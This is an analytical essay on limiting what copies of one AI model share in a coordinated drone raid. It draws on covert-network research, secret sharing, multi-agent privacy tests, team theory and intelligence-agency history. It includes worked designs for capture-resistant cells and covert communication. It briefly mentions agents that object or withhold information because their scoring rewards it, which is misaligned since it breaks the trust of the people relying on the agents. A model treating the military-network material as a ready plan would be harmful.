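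The star's average also hides a serious weakness. One time in ten, the opponent finds the center, which exposes all ten members, and removing the center leaves the other nine with no way to reach one another. The documentation of *R/secrecy.R*, a program that computes these scores, suggests that equal chances of discovery are a fair assumption early in an operation, but that central members become easier to discover later. The model represents this with an investigator who moves at random from one member to a contact, or stays put. In the long run, the investigator spends 36% of the time at the center of a ten-member star, and the star's product falls to 0.29. A ring with five extra links then scores higher, which agrees with Lindelauf and colleagues' finding that a reinforced ring or a wheel is best under this assumption.

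A headquarters that sends orders to a hundred drones is the center of a star network. If the operator can protect the headquarters, a star may still be a good choice. *A Game of Hide and Seek in Networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2019) describes a model by Goyal and Vigier in which the designer does best to form a star and spend the whole defense budget on its center. For a fleet, that could mean keeping the headquarters in a guarded building far from the fighting, but then the drones depend on a long radio link that the enemy can jam.

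An operator could also hide the instance that holds the plan among the others. Bloch and colleagues analyze a game in which a leader designs a network of n members and picks a place in it. An opponent who can see the network but not the leader's place inspects one member, removes it, and catches the leader if the leader is that member or one of its contacts. In a ring, each inspection covers three members, so the leader's chance of being caught is 3/n. The leader can lower this to 2/n by building a well-connected core, giving each core member one outer contact, and hiding among the outer members. For a hundred drones, the chance of losing the plan would fall from 3% to 2% per inspection. Removing a core member also cuts off its outer contact, but the core design still always beats the ring if the network's value is proportional to how many members remain connected.

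### Networks under repeated attack

A single capture is a mild test, because a real opponent keeps attacking and the organization keeps replacing its losses. Nagaraja and Anderson simulated this in *The topology of covert conflict* with a network of 400 nodes, a few of which had far more links than the rest. In each round the attacker destroyed ten nodes, ten new ones joined, and the survivors could rearrange their links. The attacker could see the whole network and tried to break it into pieces, while each defending node had only local information.

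When the attacker targeted the nodes with the most links, simple replacement barely helped. The network collapsed in two rounds with no recruits, three if recruits linked to survivors at random, and four if they preferred well-connected survivors.

Nagaraja and Anderson then let any node with too many links split into a group of nodes that divided its outside contacts among themselves. When the members of each group formed a ring, the network collapsed after about a dozen rounds. When every member of a group was linked to every other, as in a revolutionary cell, the network lost a few nodes each round but stayed connected. They suggest that this may partly explain why capable insurgent groups have so often used cells.

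The attacker did better by targeting the nodes that lay on the largest share of the routes between others. This split the network of cells after about 14 rounds, and the largest remaining piece then held steady at about 200 nodes. Larger cells held up better. The largest piece had about 150 nodes with cells of eight and almost 300 with cells of twenty. The best defense added delegation, in which a busy node introduces two of its contacts to each other and then drops its own link to one of them. This worked only if the network had been delegating for some time before the attack began.

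Larger cells look better in these simulations partly because the attacker destroys a node without learning anything from it. If the attacker could read the information each node held, a cell of twenty would expose more than a cell of eight. An operator therefore has to weigh the risk of the fleet breaking apart against the risk of its secrets getting out.

### Choosing the size of a cell

If the hundred drones of the radar raid work in ten sealed cells of ten, one capture exposes 10% of the fleet.

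Five captures expose less than 50% on average, because some of them may hit the same cell. The chance that a given cell escapes five random captures is

(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 0.58,

so the captor learns about 42% on average. The same calculation gives the results for other sizes:

| Cell size | Exposed by one capture | Exposed by five random captures, on average | Chance that two random instances share a cell |
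|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 9% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 19% |
| 50 | 50% | 97% | 49% |

The last column shows the drawback of this protection. An instance in a cell of ten shares its cell with only nine of the other 99, so if instances needed to consult one another at random, 91% of their exchanges would cross a cell boundary. Bigger cells would reduce the crossings but give up much of the protection. With cells of fifty, about half of the exchanges would still cross, and five captures would expose nearly everything.

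Instances that will need one another are better placed in the same cell. In the radar raid, each station is assigned to one group, whose members fly together and meet the same defenses. If good grouping keeps 90% of exchanges inside the cells, only 10% have to cross between them, and one capture still exposes a tenth of the fleet.

Grouping by place also helps when captures happen close together. If the defenders of one station bring down five drones from the group attacking it, they learn only one cell's secrets. A captor who could choose which drones to take would pick one from each of five cells and learn half the plan.

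Cells may also overlap. In *One-mode projection analysis and design of covert affiliation networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers model an organization as a collection of cells, each a subset of its members. In a fleet, an instance that belonged to two cells could carry messages between them, but its capture would expose both.

The operator can also decide how widely to share each fact. Suppose the enemy has a 5% chance of capturing each instance, independently of the others. Sharing a fact with the first instance adds five percentage points to the chance that the enemy learns it. The tenth instance adds about three points and the fiftieth only 0.4, because the enemy will probably have learned the fact from another instance. The operator should therefore be most reluctant to share facts that few instances hold. Once half the fleet needs to know the hour of an attack, for example, withholding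 it from the other half protects very little.

### Keys that no single instance holds

In *threshold secret sharing*, the operator turns a key into several numbers called shares and chooses how many are needed to rebuild it. Fewer shares than that reveal nothing about the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose that any three of five holders should be able to rebuild the key. The operator picks two random numbers, a and b, and gives holder x the share

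f(x) = key + a·x + b·x²,

keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number. With a prime of 11, a key of 7, a = 3 and b = 2, the five shares are 1, 10, 1, 7 and 6. The first three holders can recover the key by computing 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), which is 3 − 30 + 1 = −26, or 7 after adding 33 to bring it back into the range from 0 to 10.

A captor with only the first two shares cannot work out the key. Each of the eleven possible keys fits those shares with exactly one value of the third, and all eleven are equally likely. More computing power does not help, because the two shares contain no information about the key. Real systems use enormous primes, so there are far too many possible keys to guess.

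Sharing also protects against lost contact. If each holder is reachable 80% of the time, independently of the others, at least three of the five are reachable 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a key with a single holder. If the enemy has a 10% chance of capturing each holder, it gets three or more shares less than 1% of the time. If the operator had given all five a full copy of the key, the enemy would get it 41% of the time. The 94% holds only if holders lose contact independently, and a jammer may cut off all five at once.

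Secret sharing suits a key because an instance can store a key without understanding it. But an instance can use a plan only if it can read and reason about it, and a share of an encrypted plan looks like a random number. A drone holding such a share could not use it to cover for a delayed group.

The operator could encrypt the whole plan, put a copy on every drone, and divide the key so that three drones together could unlock the plan in an emergency. But the drone that read the plan would then have all of it in its context, and capturing that drone would be as bad as capturing one from a uniform fleet. Wiping the plan after use would shorten the danger without removing it. The drones would also have to decide when to release their shares of the key. Someone who captured one drone would have one share, and could ask two loyal drones for theirs by claiming that there was an emergency.

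Cryptographers have ways to compute on shares of a secret without reassembling it, but in the usual methods the holders have to exchange messages repeatedly during the calculation. Running a large language model this way would take far more communication than is possible for a fleet whose signals are jammed.

### Tests with AI agents

Designers of multi-agent software have begun to measure the effects of limiting what agents tell one another. The attacker in these tests is usually a program that reads some of the agents' messages, and the secrets at risk are mostly private facts about people.

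In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a form of need-to-know. In one example, one agent knows why someone is unavailable, but the agent arranging a meeting needs only a time that works. For each exchange, the application supplies a list of possible messages, ranging from a full explanation to a bare confirmation. The system discards those that would not let the recipient do its job and sends the least revealing of the rest. Each message carries rules about who may receive it, for what purpose and for how long, and whether anyone may forward or store it. A separate program enforces the rules, so the agents do not have to remember them.

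The main test ran 200 scenarios on each of three small language models. To measure leakage, Xu and colleagues trained attackers to guess the private facts, first from the final output alone and then with the internal messages as well. The internal messages raised the best attacker's accuracy by 32.6 percentage points under unrestricted sharing and by 3.5 points under the need-to-know system. The need-to-know system also raised task success from 37.3% to 56.7%.

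The restricted agents therefore did better work. The form of the messages probably explains much of this, because a policy that sent only brief confirmations reached 52.8%. The result also fits McEntire's finding that extra context can interfere with an agent's work. But models with seven or eight billion parameters are easily distracted, and stronger models might gain less from shorter messages.

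Tighter limits did eventually hurt performance. In one version, the system kept a running total of how much the agents had revealed and refused to exceed a set budget. Cutting the budget to a tenth lowered the best attacker's gain from 4.8 points to 1.2, but also lowered task success from 56.7% to 42.1%. The agents gave up without an answer in about a quarter of the runs, compared with 5% under the larger budget.

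A running total matters because individually harmless messages can together reveal a secret. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) argues that a chain of agents can leak a lot even if each agent stays within its own limit. An operator who checks only what each drone is allowed to send could therefore underestimate what an eavesdropper would learn from all of them.

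Sharing too little information also causes problems. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), agents scheduled meetings when each could see only its own user's calendar. Agents that kept quiet to protect privacy sometimes withheld information the others needed to share the inconvenience fairly. However, the amount of communication did not predict better schedules.

Deciding who should receive a fact is also easier than stopping it from spreading. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios with no attacker and different patterns of links between agents. They counted how often a protected fact reached an unauthorized agent that was present only because the group had been enlarged. In their main setup, this happened in 35% of scenarios for a star of seven agents, 44% when all seven were linked to one another, and 50% for a hierarchy. The facts spread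 because agents passed on what they had been told in the course of their work.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a filter that checks each recipient's authorization before a message goes out. It cut the share of protected facts that got through from 96.7% to 29.3%, while letting through 94.1% of permitted disclosures. Removing every sensitive item the system detected cut leaks to a similar level, 28.3%, but let through only 20.5% of permitted disclosures. Most of the remaining leaks happened because the system did not recognize the fact. The figures do not show whether the agents completed their tasks.

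The effect of the links depends on the software. When Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated the test with a different program for coordinating the agents, the hierarchy's rate fell to 25%, below the rate when all seven agents were linked to one another. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed an attacker inside groups of four to six agents. They generally found the most leakage when every agent was linked to every other, and less in chains and trees. In a six-agent star running on Llama 3.1 70B, an attacker at the center recovered 26% of an outer agent's secrets, twice the 13% recovered by an attacker at another outer position.

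Liu and colleagues found that times and places leaked much more readily than names or official identity numbers, perhaps because models have learned to withhold those. This is a problem for a fleet whose main secrets are routes, targets and attack times.

### Needs that nobody planned for

All of these designs depend on predicting which instances will need which facts, so they are open to Hayek's objection that people discover what they need to know while they act.

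The closest experimental evidence is a second test by Xu and colleagues, which used 400 tasks that required evidence derived from private information. In many of these tasks, no brief, harmless message would have been enough.

| Policy | Task success | Forbidden information exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sharing | 86.5% | 58.4% of cases |
| Least revealing message that is sufficient | 68.4% | 4.2% |
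| The same, with a running limit | 64.1% | 2.9% |
| The same, with a trusted broker for difficult cases | 80.4% | 1.6% |

Here need-to-know access lowered task success by about 18 percentage points, although it had improved results in the main test. The broker, a program trusted with the private information, handled about 42% of the cases and recovered most of the loss by doing the sensitive part of the work itself and returning only the answer. In a fleet, the broker would be another headquarters that the operator had to protect, and jamming would cut the drones off from it.

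Unlike a commander, the designers of these tests also knew what kinds of tasks were coming and could write the list of possible messages to fit them. If the right message is not on the list, the system can only refuse, ask a person, or hand the problem to the broker.

A designer can plan for some surprises, but each precaution requires sharing more information. In the radar raid, the operator could tell each group the next group's target as well as its own, so that every station has a backup group. One capture would then expose two stations, and five random captures would expose 68% of the stations on average, up from 42%. With two backup groups per station, the figure would be 84%, so protection against a few storms would remove most of the secrecy the cells were meant to provide.

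Real covert groups may face a similar pressure. The 2019 review describes a study that found that the networks behind attacks in Southeast Asia and Madrid all became denser as the attacks approached. The researchers' explanation was that groups preparing to act do not spend effort perfecting their structure, particularly if they feel safe. Another possibility is that people need to tell one another more as the work becomes concrete.

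Some needs are impossible to list beforehand because they arise from facts that nobody has yet. Suppose that, on the way in, drone 12 of group two sees a truck towing a radar away from the coast. The radar is group seven's target, and group seven is about to arrive at an empty site. Drone 12 does not know that group seven exists, so it cannot tell who needs to hear about the truck. It could broadcast the sighting to every drone in range, which would warn the enemy if the enemy had captured one, or it could follow its rules and stay silent.

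## Whether identical reasoning can replace shared facts

Whether copies with different facts can still coordinate by predicting one another is partly a mathematical question. Economists and computer scientists worked out much of the mathematics long before anyone could run a fleet of language models. Their theories covered groups of loyal members who all follow a common program.

### Two copies and two landing sites

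Suppose that two drones have lost contact and can land at either of two sites, one in the north and one in the south.

If the drones only need to meet, identical reasoning is enough. Agents with the same goal can still have a coordination problem, as Hao, Ding and colleagues point out in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), and here the shared goal of meeting does not determine the site. But each drone can work out where a copy of itself would go, and if the model reliably favors the north, both will land there. This works less well if the choice is partly random. If each independently picks the north 90% of the time, they meet with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The drones have also flown different routes, so each has to ignore anything in its own context that might lead it to choose differently.

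Now suppose that enemy troops hold one of the sites, each equally likely, and that only drone A has seen which. The drones have to meet at the safe one. Drone B can work out that A will go wherever it saw no troops, but B does not know where that is. Whatever B chooses, it will be right half the time, because nothing in its weights or context depends on where the troops are. A can predict B's choice and join it there, but half the time they would both land among the troops. A single bit from A ("north" or "south") would raise their chance of success from 50% to 100%. If both drones instead knew only that the north was safe 80% of the time, B could go north and be right 80% of the time, but being identical to A would not improve those odds.

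If the drones have to cover both sites, one each, being identical is a handicap. Two copies with the same context and no randomness always choose the same site. If each tosses a fair coin, they still collide half the time, and no other shared odds do better. The tosses must be independent, since copies that start from the same random seed make the same "random" choices. The chance of success falls sharply with more drones. If ten drones each pick one of ten radar stations at random, they cover all ten with probability 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,800.

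Numbering the drones solves this. If drones 1 and 2 both follow the rule that odd numbers go north, they always separate. In the radar raid, even the drones that carried the whole plan had to know which line was theirs. An operator therefore never wants complete uniformity, because copies need some difference in context to divide the work. A number reveals little to a captor, who learns from the number 37 mainly that there are probably at least 37 drones. But numbers settle only the choices that the operator has written rules for. If drone 2 crashes, drone 1 needs to know that before it can decide whether to move.

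### What a fact is worth to a team

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a *theory of teams*. In The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information.

In the theory, the world is in some state s that nobody fully sees. Member i observes part of it, written ηᵢ(s), and follows a rule δᵢ that turns each possible observation into an action. A designer who knows how likely each state is picks the rules that give the highest expected payoff, Ω. If the members communicate, each has more to base its action on, and Ω may rise. The value of the communication is the increase:

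V = Ω(with communication) − Ω(without communication).

If the two drones score 1 for success and 0 for failure, and they have to meet at the safe site, A's message raises their expected score from 0.5 to 1, so it is worth 0.5. When any meeting place will do and the model reliably picks the north, the same message is worth nothing because it does not improve either drone's actions. Information has value to a team only if it leads to better actions, so an operator can withhold the rest without hurting performance.

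The theory assumes the team has everything that identical weights could provide. The members want the same thing, and the designer chooses all their rules together, so each can know exactly how the others will respond to any observation. The designer can also write a different rule for each member, which serves the same purpose as the numbers that the two drones needed to separate. Any value communication still has under these conditions must come from facts that some members lack.

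Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, asked readers to imagine a systems engineer programming computers that can exchange only limited information. In their model, n factories draw on one scarce resource. Each factory's manager sees two local conditions and makes one local decision, while a resource manager sees the total supply and divides it up. Groves and Radner compared complete communication, in which everybody learns everything, with a single exchange of short messages. In that exchange, the resource manager announces a price that reflects the supply, and each factory's manager replies with one number, the factory's demand.

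The short messages did almost as well. Sending the resource manager both local conditions instead of the one demand figure gained nothing at all. If the total supply is fixed, the value of the short messages as a share of the value of complete communication works out to

(1 − q²) / (1 − q²(n − 1)/n),

where q, a number between −1 and 1, measures how strongly a factory's local decision interacts with the amount of resource it gets. With q = 0.5, the share is 86% for two factories, 97% for ten and 99.7% for a hundred.

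This result favors running a large fleet on need-to-know, since no factory manager learns anything about another factory and the team still gets nearly the full benefit. A hundred drones that shared one jamming aircraft could perhaps work this way, each sending headquarters a number for how badly it needed cover. But Groves and Radner assumed that the payoff is quadratic, that local conditions are independent of one another, that the factories affect each other only through the resource, and that the messages arrive. The radar raid fits these assumptions much less well, because one storm may delay several groups at once and group five has to take over group four's work.

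How much the members should have in common depends on how their actions combine. In *How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?*, Prat (1998) considers "supermodular" payoffs, which roughly means that when one member does more, it becomes more worthwhile for the others to do more. A manager then does best to hire members who all have the same information. An attack that succeeds only if every drone joins in has this kind of payoff. Covering two sites has the opposite kind, since a second drone at the northern site is less useful once the first is there.

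The nearest mathematical counterpart to need-to-know is a *sufficient statistic*. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes it, for a team, as a compressed version of a member's measurements that still allows the best decisions. The demand figure in the factory model is an example. Which details a member can drop depends on the whole problem, including what the other members see and what the team is trying to achieve, so a member who knows only its own part generally cannot work this out. It is hard even for a designer who knows everything, because finding the best rules for a team is NP-hard in general, and no known method solves all large cases quickly.

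Thomas Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, also considers organizations whose members behave like "well-programmed robots". He counts the cost of gathering and sending information as he would for human members, and calls it wasteful to collect everything in one place because much of it would go unused. The risk of capture, which he does not consider, would be a second reason to leave some facts where they are.

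### Planning for agents that see different things

An operator could try to replace communication with a better plan that gives each drone its own instructions for everything it might see. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) shows how hard it can be to find the best such plan.

The problems studied unfold in steps. At each step, the agents' actions and chance determine the next state of the world and the reward. The planner's goal is to maximize the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. The table shows how hard it is to tell whether any plan can reach a given total.

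| Who acts on what information | Complexity class | Time needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete | Polynomial: grows as a fixed power of the problem's size |
| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known exact methods |
| Two or more agents that see different parts | NEXP-complete | Certainly not polynomial, and probably doubly exponential |

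A doubly exponential quantity has an exponent that itself grows exponentially. For example, suppose each of two drones makes five decisions, with two options each time, and makes one of two possible observations between decisions. Each drone must then prepare for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, so it has 2³¹, or about two billion, possible plans. The pair has 2⁶², or nearly five quintillion. A sixth decision raises the pair's total to 2¹²⁶, a number with 38 digits.

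A single drone would also have billions of plans, but it can summarize everything it has seen as a probability for each state of the world and plan from there. With two drones, those probabilities are not enough, because the best action for one also depends on what the other has seen and will do about it.

The proof of this result also bears on identical copies. Bernstein and his co-authors construct a puzzle in which two agents each see one position on an enormous grid and must name a tile for it. Neither knows which position the other has. The agents lose a point if their answers break the rules for which tiles may go side by side, or if they name different tiles for the same position. They can be sure of never losing a point only if both use the same valid tiling of the whole grid, so the perfect team is a pair of identical agents. Copies could easily agree to use the same tiling, but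 finding a valid one would be as hard for them as for anyone else.

The result applies to finding the exact optimum in the worst case. An operator might face an easier problem or settle for a plan that is merely good. The result also assumes that the agents cannot pool what they see. Agents with the same information are no harder to plan for than one agent, so a fleet whose members constantly shared everything would avoid the extra difficulty. Planning for a divided fleet is still harder, but headquarters does that work before the mission, when time and computers are plentiful.

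In this model, each agent needs only its own part of the finished plan. An operator who managed to compute the whole plan could therefore give drone 37 only its own instructions, which would allow for storms, crashes and late arrivals in other groups as well as is possible without messages. But the operator would have to anticipate all those events. The instructions would also be longer than a single route, and anyone who captured drone 37 could learn something about the rest of the operation from what the drone had orders to look for.

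### Messages that may not arrive

*Common knowledge* of a fact means that everyone in a group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) explain why it matters with an old puzzle about two generals. Their armies are on opposite hills and will win only if they attack together. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

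General A sends a message proposing to attack at dawn. A will not attack without knowing that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. Now B will not attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that too. No number of confirmations is enough. To see why, suppose that some procedure worked, and that no procedure worked with fewer delivered messages. Whoever sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general would have to attack even if it hadn't arrived. The procedure would then work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that none worked with fewer.

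Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if communication is not guaranteed, a group has common knowledge of a fact at a given time only if it would have had it at that time without receiving any messages. They define communication as not guaranteed when two conditions hold. It must always be possible that no more messages will arrive, and a member that has received nothing for a while must be unable to rule out that nobody else has received anything in that time either. A fleet under heavy jamming would meet both conditions.

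The proof holds even if the generals have identical minds. It already assumes that they follow a procedure fixed in advance and that A can take B's half of it into account. A can be certain that B will attack on receiving the message and still not know whether B received it.

The drones can still use common knowledge from before the mission. Halpern and Moses mention information that a designer has "inserted into" the processors before they join the system. A model's weights fit that description, and so does a plan that every drone loads before takeoff and knows the others have loaded. They also point out that if everyone can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. A hundred drones with accurate clocks and a preloaded order to attack at 5:40 can strike together in radio silence, but they cannot reliably agree to move the attack to 5:50 once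 the jamming has started.

Need-to-know rules can remove common knowledge of a fact even when every member knows it. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads, who can each see every forehead but their own. If there are two children and both are muddy, each already knows that at least one of them is muddy before their father announces it. His announcement lets each child know that the other knows it too. When he asks whether either can prove they are muddy and neither can, each realizes that the other must see mud, so both can answer the next time he asks. If he had told each child secretly instead, neither could have worked out that they were muddy.

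A need-to-know briefing is a private conversation of this sort. An operator could tell all hundred drones to attack at 5:40 and still leave each one unsure whether any other drone had been given the same time. The operator can fix this by adding a sentence to the orders saying that every drone has received the same time and this same sentence. A captor would learn a little more from the added sentence, but would probably have guessed it anyway.

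In practice, commanders do not insist on certainty. Suppose General A sends three messengers with the same message and attacks regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. If the enemy catches each messenger one time in ten, A attacks alone only one time in a thousand. That figure holds only if the losses are independent, which they may not be under jamming. Halpern and Moses accept that joint action can be made highly probable under suitable assumptions about delivery.

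Uncertain delays are a much smaller problem than lost messages. Halpern and Moses found that common knowledge in their strict sense is impossible if nobody can say exactly when messages will arrive, even if every message does. In *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023), Gonczarowski and Moses say they think this definition is too strict. They propose one based on what each party knows at a particular event, such as sending or receiving a message, instead of at a shared instant. In their example, one general sends an emissary around noon who will take between one and two hours but is sure to arrive. The first general prepares after sending the emissary and the second after receiving him, and both are ready by sundown. The new definition does not help when the emissary may never arrive. Drones could therefore still act together using slow messages that always arrived, but would have to accept some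 risk if messages were sometimes lost, even if they were fast.

### What copies have to tell one another

If instances have to communicate, an operator who cares about secrecy will want them to reveal as little as possible. But letting them share only their conclusions, and not the underlying facts, can work very badly, as Chu and Shen (2026) show in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*

In one example, one agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the customer received. Each type is equally likely in both cases. Whichever type an agent has seen, it correctly reports a 50% chance that the connectors match. The two agents can exchange these reports forever and learn nothing, even though their combined knowledge is enough to determine the answer. If either agent named the connector it saw, the other would know whether they match.

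Conclusions are sometimes enough. Three sensors that are each right 70% of the time, and whose errors are independent, can report only their probabilities without losing anything. If all three put the chance of a fault at 70%, and a fault was as likely as not to begin with, the combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a 93% chance. If the agents also share some evidence, each has already counted it, so whoever combines the reports must remove the repeats:

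combined odds = (product of the agents' odds) / (odds from the shared evidence)ⁿ⁻¹,

where n is the number of agents. This requires knowing what evidence the agents have in common, which a need-to-know rule may hide.

Chu and Shen tested this on two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. In a harder version of the connector task, agents also had to compare capacities and temperature ratings. Combining their probability reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Both models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the errors came from information missing from the reports, not from faulty reasoning.

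A fleet could easily run into the connector problem. One drone might know which frequency a radar uses, and another might know which frequencies its own jammer can block. If a rule let them share only estimates, they could not find out whether the jammer would work. A trusted broker like the one Xu and colleagues tested could take both facts and return a yes or no, but the drones would have to be able to reach it.

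Even if instances are allowed to share facts, they have to know which facts to share. Chu and Shen describe one agent that has a manual of yes-or-no entries and another that needs a single entry. If the manual has 1,024 entries and the second agent asks first, it needs 10 bits to name the entry (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and the reply takes one more, for a total of 11. If the agent with the manual has to send its message without knowing which entry is needed, it must send about 1,024 bits. That figure assumes that any entry might be needed, messages go only one way, and the answer has to be reliable.

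In the experiments, one agent held a manual of 16 or 64 entries and could deliver only 64 tokens of text to a second agent. When the second agent asked first, both models answered all 100 questions correctly. When a program sent as many entries as would fit, without knowing the question, they answered 74 correctly. Letting the models choose which entries to send was worse, and the right entry reached the second agent in only 10 of 100 cases for the smaller model and 19 for the larger. When the first agent knew the question from the start, asking was unnecessary, and both methods scored 100.

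The benefit of asking also disappeared when a compact code let the whole manual fit into the message. The code fit 1,024 entries into 256 tokens, although the larger model read it correctly in only 22 of 25 cases until Chu and Shen allowed it more reasoning. A third model, Gemma-4-E4B, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges. It gave 35 right answers when it was supposed to ask first and 37 when it wasn't. These are small models on artificial tasks, and stronger ones would presumably ask more reliably, but the difference between 11 bits and 1,024 would remain.

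The manual example shows the choices open to an operator who wants to apply need-to-know. Each protects something and gives something else away.

| Arrangement | Bits sent | Who must know which entry is needed | What the recipient's captor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the whole manual | About 1,024 | Only the recipient | Every entry |
| Answer a question | 11 | The recipient, who tells the holder | One entry, and whatever else it can ask for |
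| Send the right entry unasked | 1 | The holder, in advance | One entry |

Sending the right entry unasked reveals the least and uses the least radio time, but the holder must already know what the recipient is doing. Under need-to-know, someone therefore still needs a wide view, and that role shifts to whoever decides what the others need.

If instances ask for information when they need it, none of them has to know the whole situation, but their questions also reveal secrets. A drone from group five that asks for the location of group four's station reveals that group four is in trouble and that group five is about to take its place. Encryption can hide the question from an eavesdropper, but the instance that answers has to read it, and that instance may be the captured one. Cryptographic methods known as private information retrieval can fetch a database entry without revealing which one.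 However, they take more communication or computing than a plain question, and they only retrieve entries, whereas a drone may need another instance to understand its situation and give advice.

Group seven would also have trouble learning through questions that a truck has towed its target radar away, since it has no reason to ask drone 12. It could regularly ask every drone in range whether the radar had moved, but each time it would reveal its target to any drone in enemy hands.

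An operator could limit how many questions each instance may ask, so that a captor could not request all 1,024 entries one at a time. But a loyal drone in an unforeseen emergency may need to ask more questions than the operator expected.

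## Whether the costs of need-to-know come from human motives or missing information

Intelligence agencies and armies have used need-to-know rules for decades, often with bad results. Officials have hoarded secrets to protect their own positions, and people have made mistakes because facts they needed were kept from them. Copies of one loyal model would avoid the hoarding but could still lack needed facts, so it matters how much of the harm came from each cause.

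A rough way to sort the cases is to imagine each one with the same secrecy rules and the same division of facts, but with officials who are loyal to the whole organization and don't care about their careers. Any problems that would remain came from missing information, and the rest came from motives. This sorting is mostly inference, because the people who investigated the cases rarely separated the causes this way.

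### How the rule works in practice

The US government protects some secrets with a *codeword compartment*, in addition to requiring a clearance and a need-to-know decision. *A Critique of the Codeword Compartment in the CIA* (CIA, 1977), an internal study, examined these compartments. They usually protect information from technical collection, such as intercepted messages or satellite photographs. An official enters a compartment by taking an oath and receives a distinctive letter on their badge. Some compartments contain smaller ones that each require a separate approval, and anyone whose work involved every part of one such complex needed about six approvals.

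The agency that collects the information generally controls who receives it. In the 1970s an agency could create a compartment on its own authority and then decide whether to release the full text, a summary or nothing. The CIA had no central office that could say which approvals an employee held, and it was hard to find anyone who knew of every compartment.

Before an analyst could send compartmented information to outsiders, someone had to *sanitize* it by removing whatever might reveal the source. By one estimate, this removed a quarter to a third of the original. Two experienced analysts said that, with little guidance and a deadline, they quickly cut everything that looked sensitive. An AI instance could sanitize an item faster, but to do it well it would have to know the part of the secret that made the item sensitive.

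The CIA estimated that employees probably spent half their working hours on some facet of compartmented intelligence. The study did not measure how much of that time the rules wasted. In a survey of 163 employees, 73% said they had not been denied codeword information. This is a good result for the system, but people can report a denial only if they know there was something to ask for.

### Costs that loyal copies would escape

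Detailed interviews for the same study revealed more problems than the survey did. The last column of the table shows the results of the test of loyal officials.

| Complaint in the 1977 study | Would loyal copies have the problem? |
|---|---|
| Employees collected clearances as status symbols | No |
| Writers piled codewords onto reports to get readers' attention | No |
| The Navy allowed the CIA too few places in its compartments, so managers moved people in and out | Partly: the Navy was guarding fragile sources, but it did not base the number on the CIA's needs |
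| The National Security Agency (NSA) sent summaries when analysts wanted the full intercepted messages | Partly: the NSA feared leaks, but it also could not tell which details an analyst would use |
| Analysts did not request satellite photographs because they did not know these were available | Yes |
| Information about lasers lay unused in the files because nobody knew it was there | Yes |

The dispute over intercepts shows how hard it can be to separate motives from missing information. The NSA knew how it had obtained a message and what damage a leak would do, while the CIA analyst knew what question the message might answer. Two loyal copies of an AI in those positions would also have trouble agreeing on how much to release, because each would lack what the other knew.

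Career incentives are easier to identify as a human motive. The 9/11 Commission found in *Unity of Effort in Sharing Information*, a section of its final report, that security requirements encouraged agencies to classify and compartment too much information. Officials risked criminal, civil or administrative penalties for sharing information, could expect little reward for it, and were not punished for failing to share.

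An officer's personal incentives can distort the decision to share a report. Suppose sharing it would bring the country a benefit of 10, with a 1% chance of a leak that would do 50 in damage. The expected loss is only 0.5, so the country gains if the officer shares it. But suppose the officer would receive a hundredth of the benefit in credit and would personally lose 20 if the report leaked. The officer then compares a gain of 0.1 with an expected loss of 0.2 and withholds the report. A loyal copy would compare 10 with 0.5 and share it, if the rules allowed.

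The distortion has outlasted the reforms that followed 2001. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) draws on more than 35 interviews with current and former officials and experts. It finds that US agencies often mark reports as not releasable to foreigners even when they reveal no very sensitive source, and that an officer who shares something by mistake can face harsh penalties.

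An operator could accidentally build the same incentives into a fleet. If training punishes a model heavily for leaks but hardly at all for withholding information a partner needed, the model may learn to behave like the cautious officer. McEntire's reviewing agents had a similar problem, since they raised objections because the scoring rewarded objections. Copies would avoid this problem only if their training penalized both kinds of mistake.

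### Facts that nobody knew to ask for

In January 2000 the NSA had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, who became one of the September 11 hijackers. The agency had not distributed it. Other officials could have obtained it by asking, but according to *Unity of Effort in Sharing Information*, nobody did. More loyal officials would not have asked either, because they would have had no way of knowing that the question was worth asking.

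The commission objected that need-to-know works only if somebody can predict who will need a fact, which resembles Hayek's point about central planning. It proposed that each report begin with the facts in their most shareable form, separate from the details of how an agency had obtained them. Any reader could then ask for more, and the network would record who had asked. In a fleet, every instance would need enough information to recognize a useful question, so anyone who captured an instance would learn at least that much.

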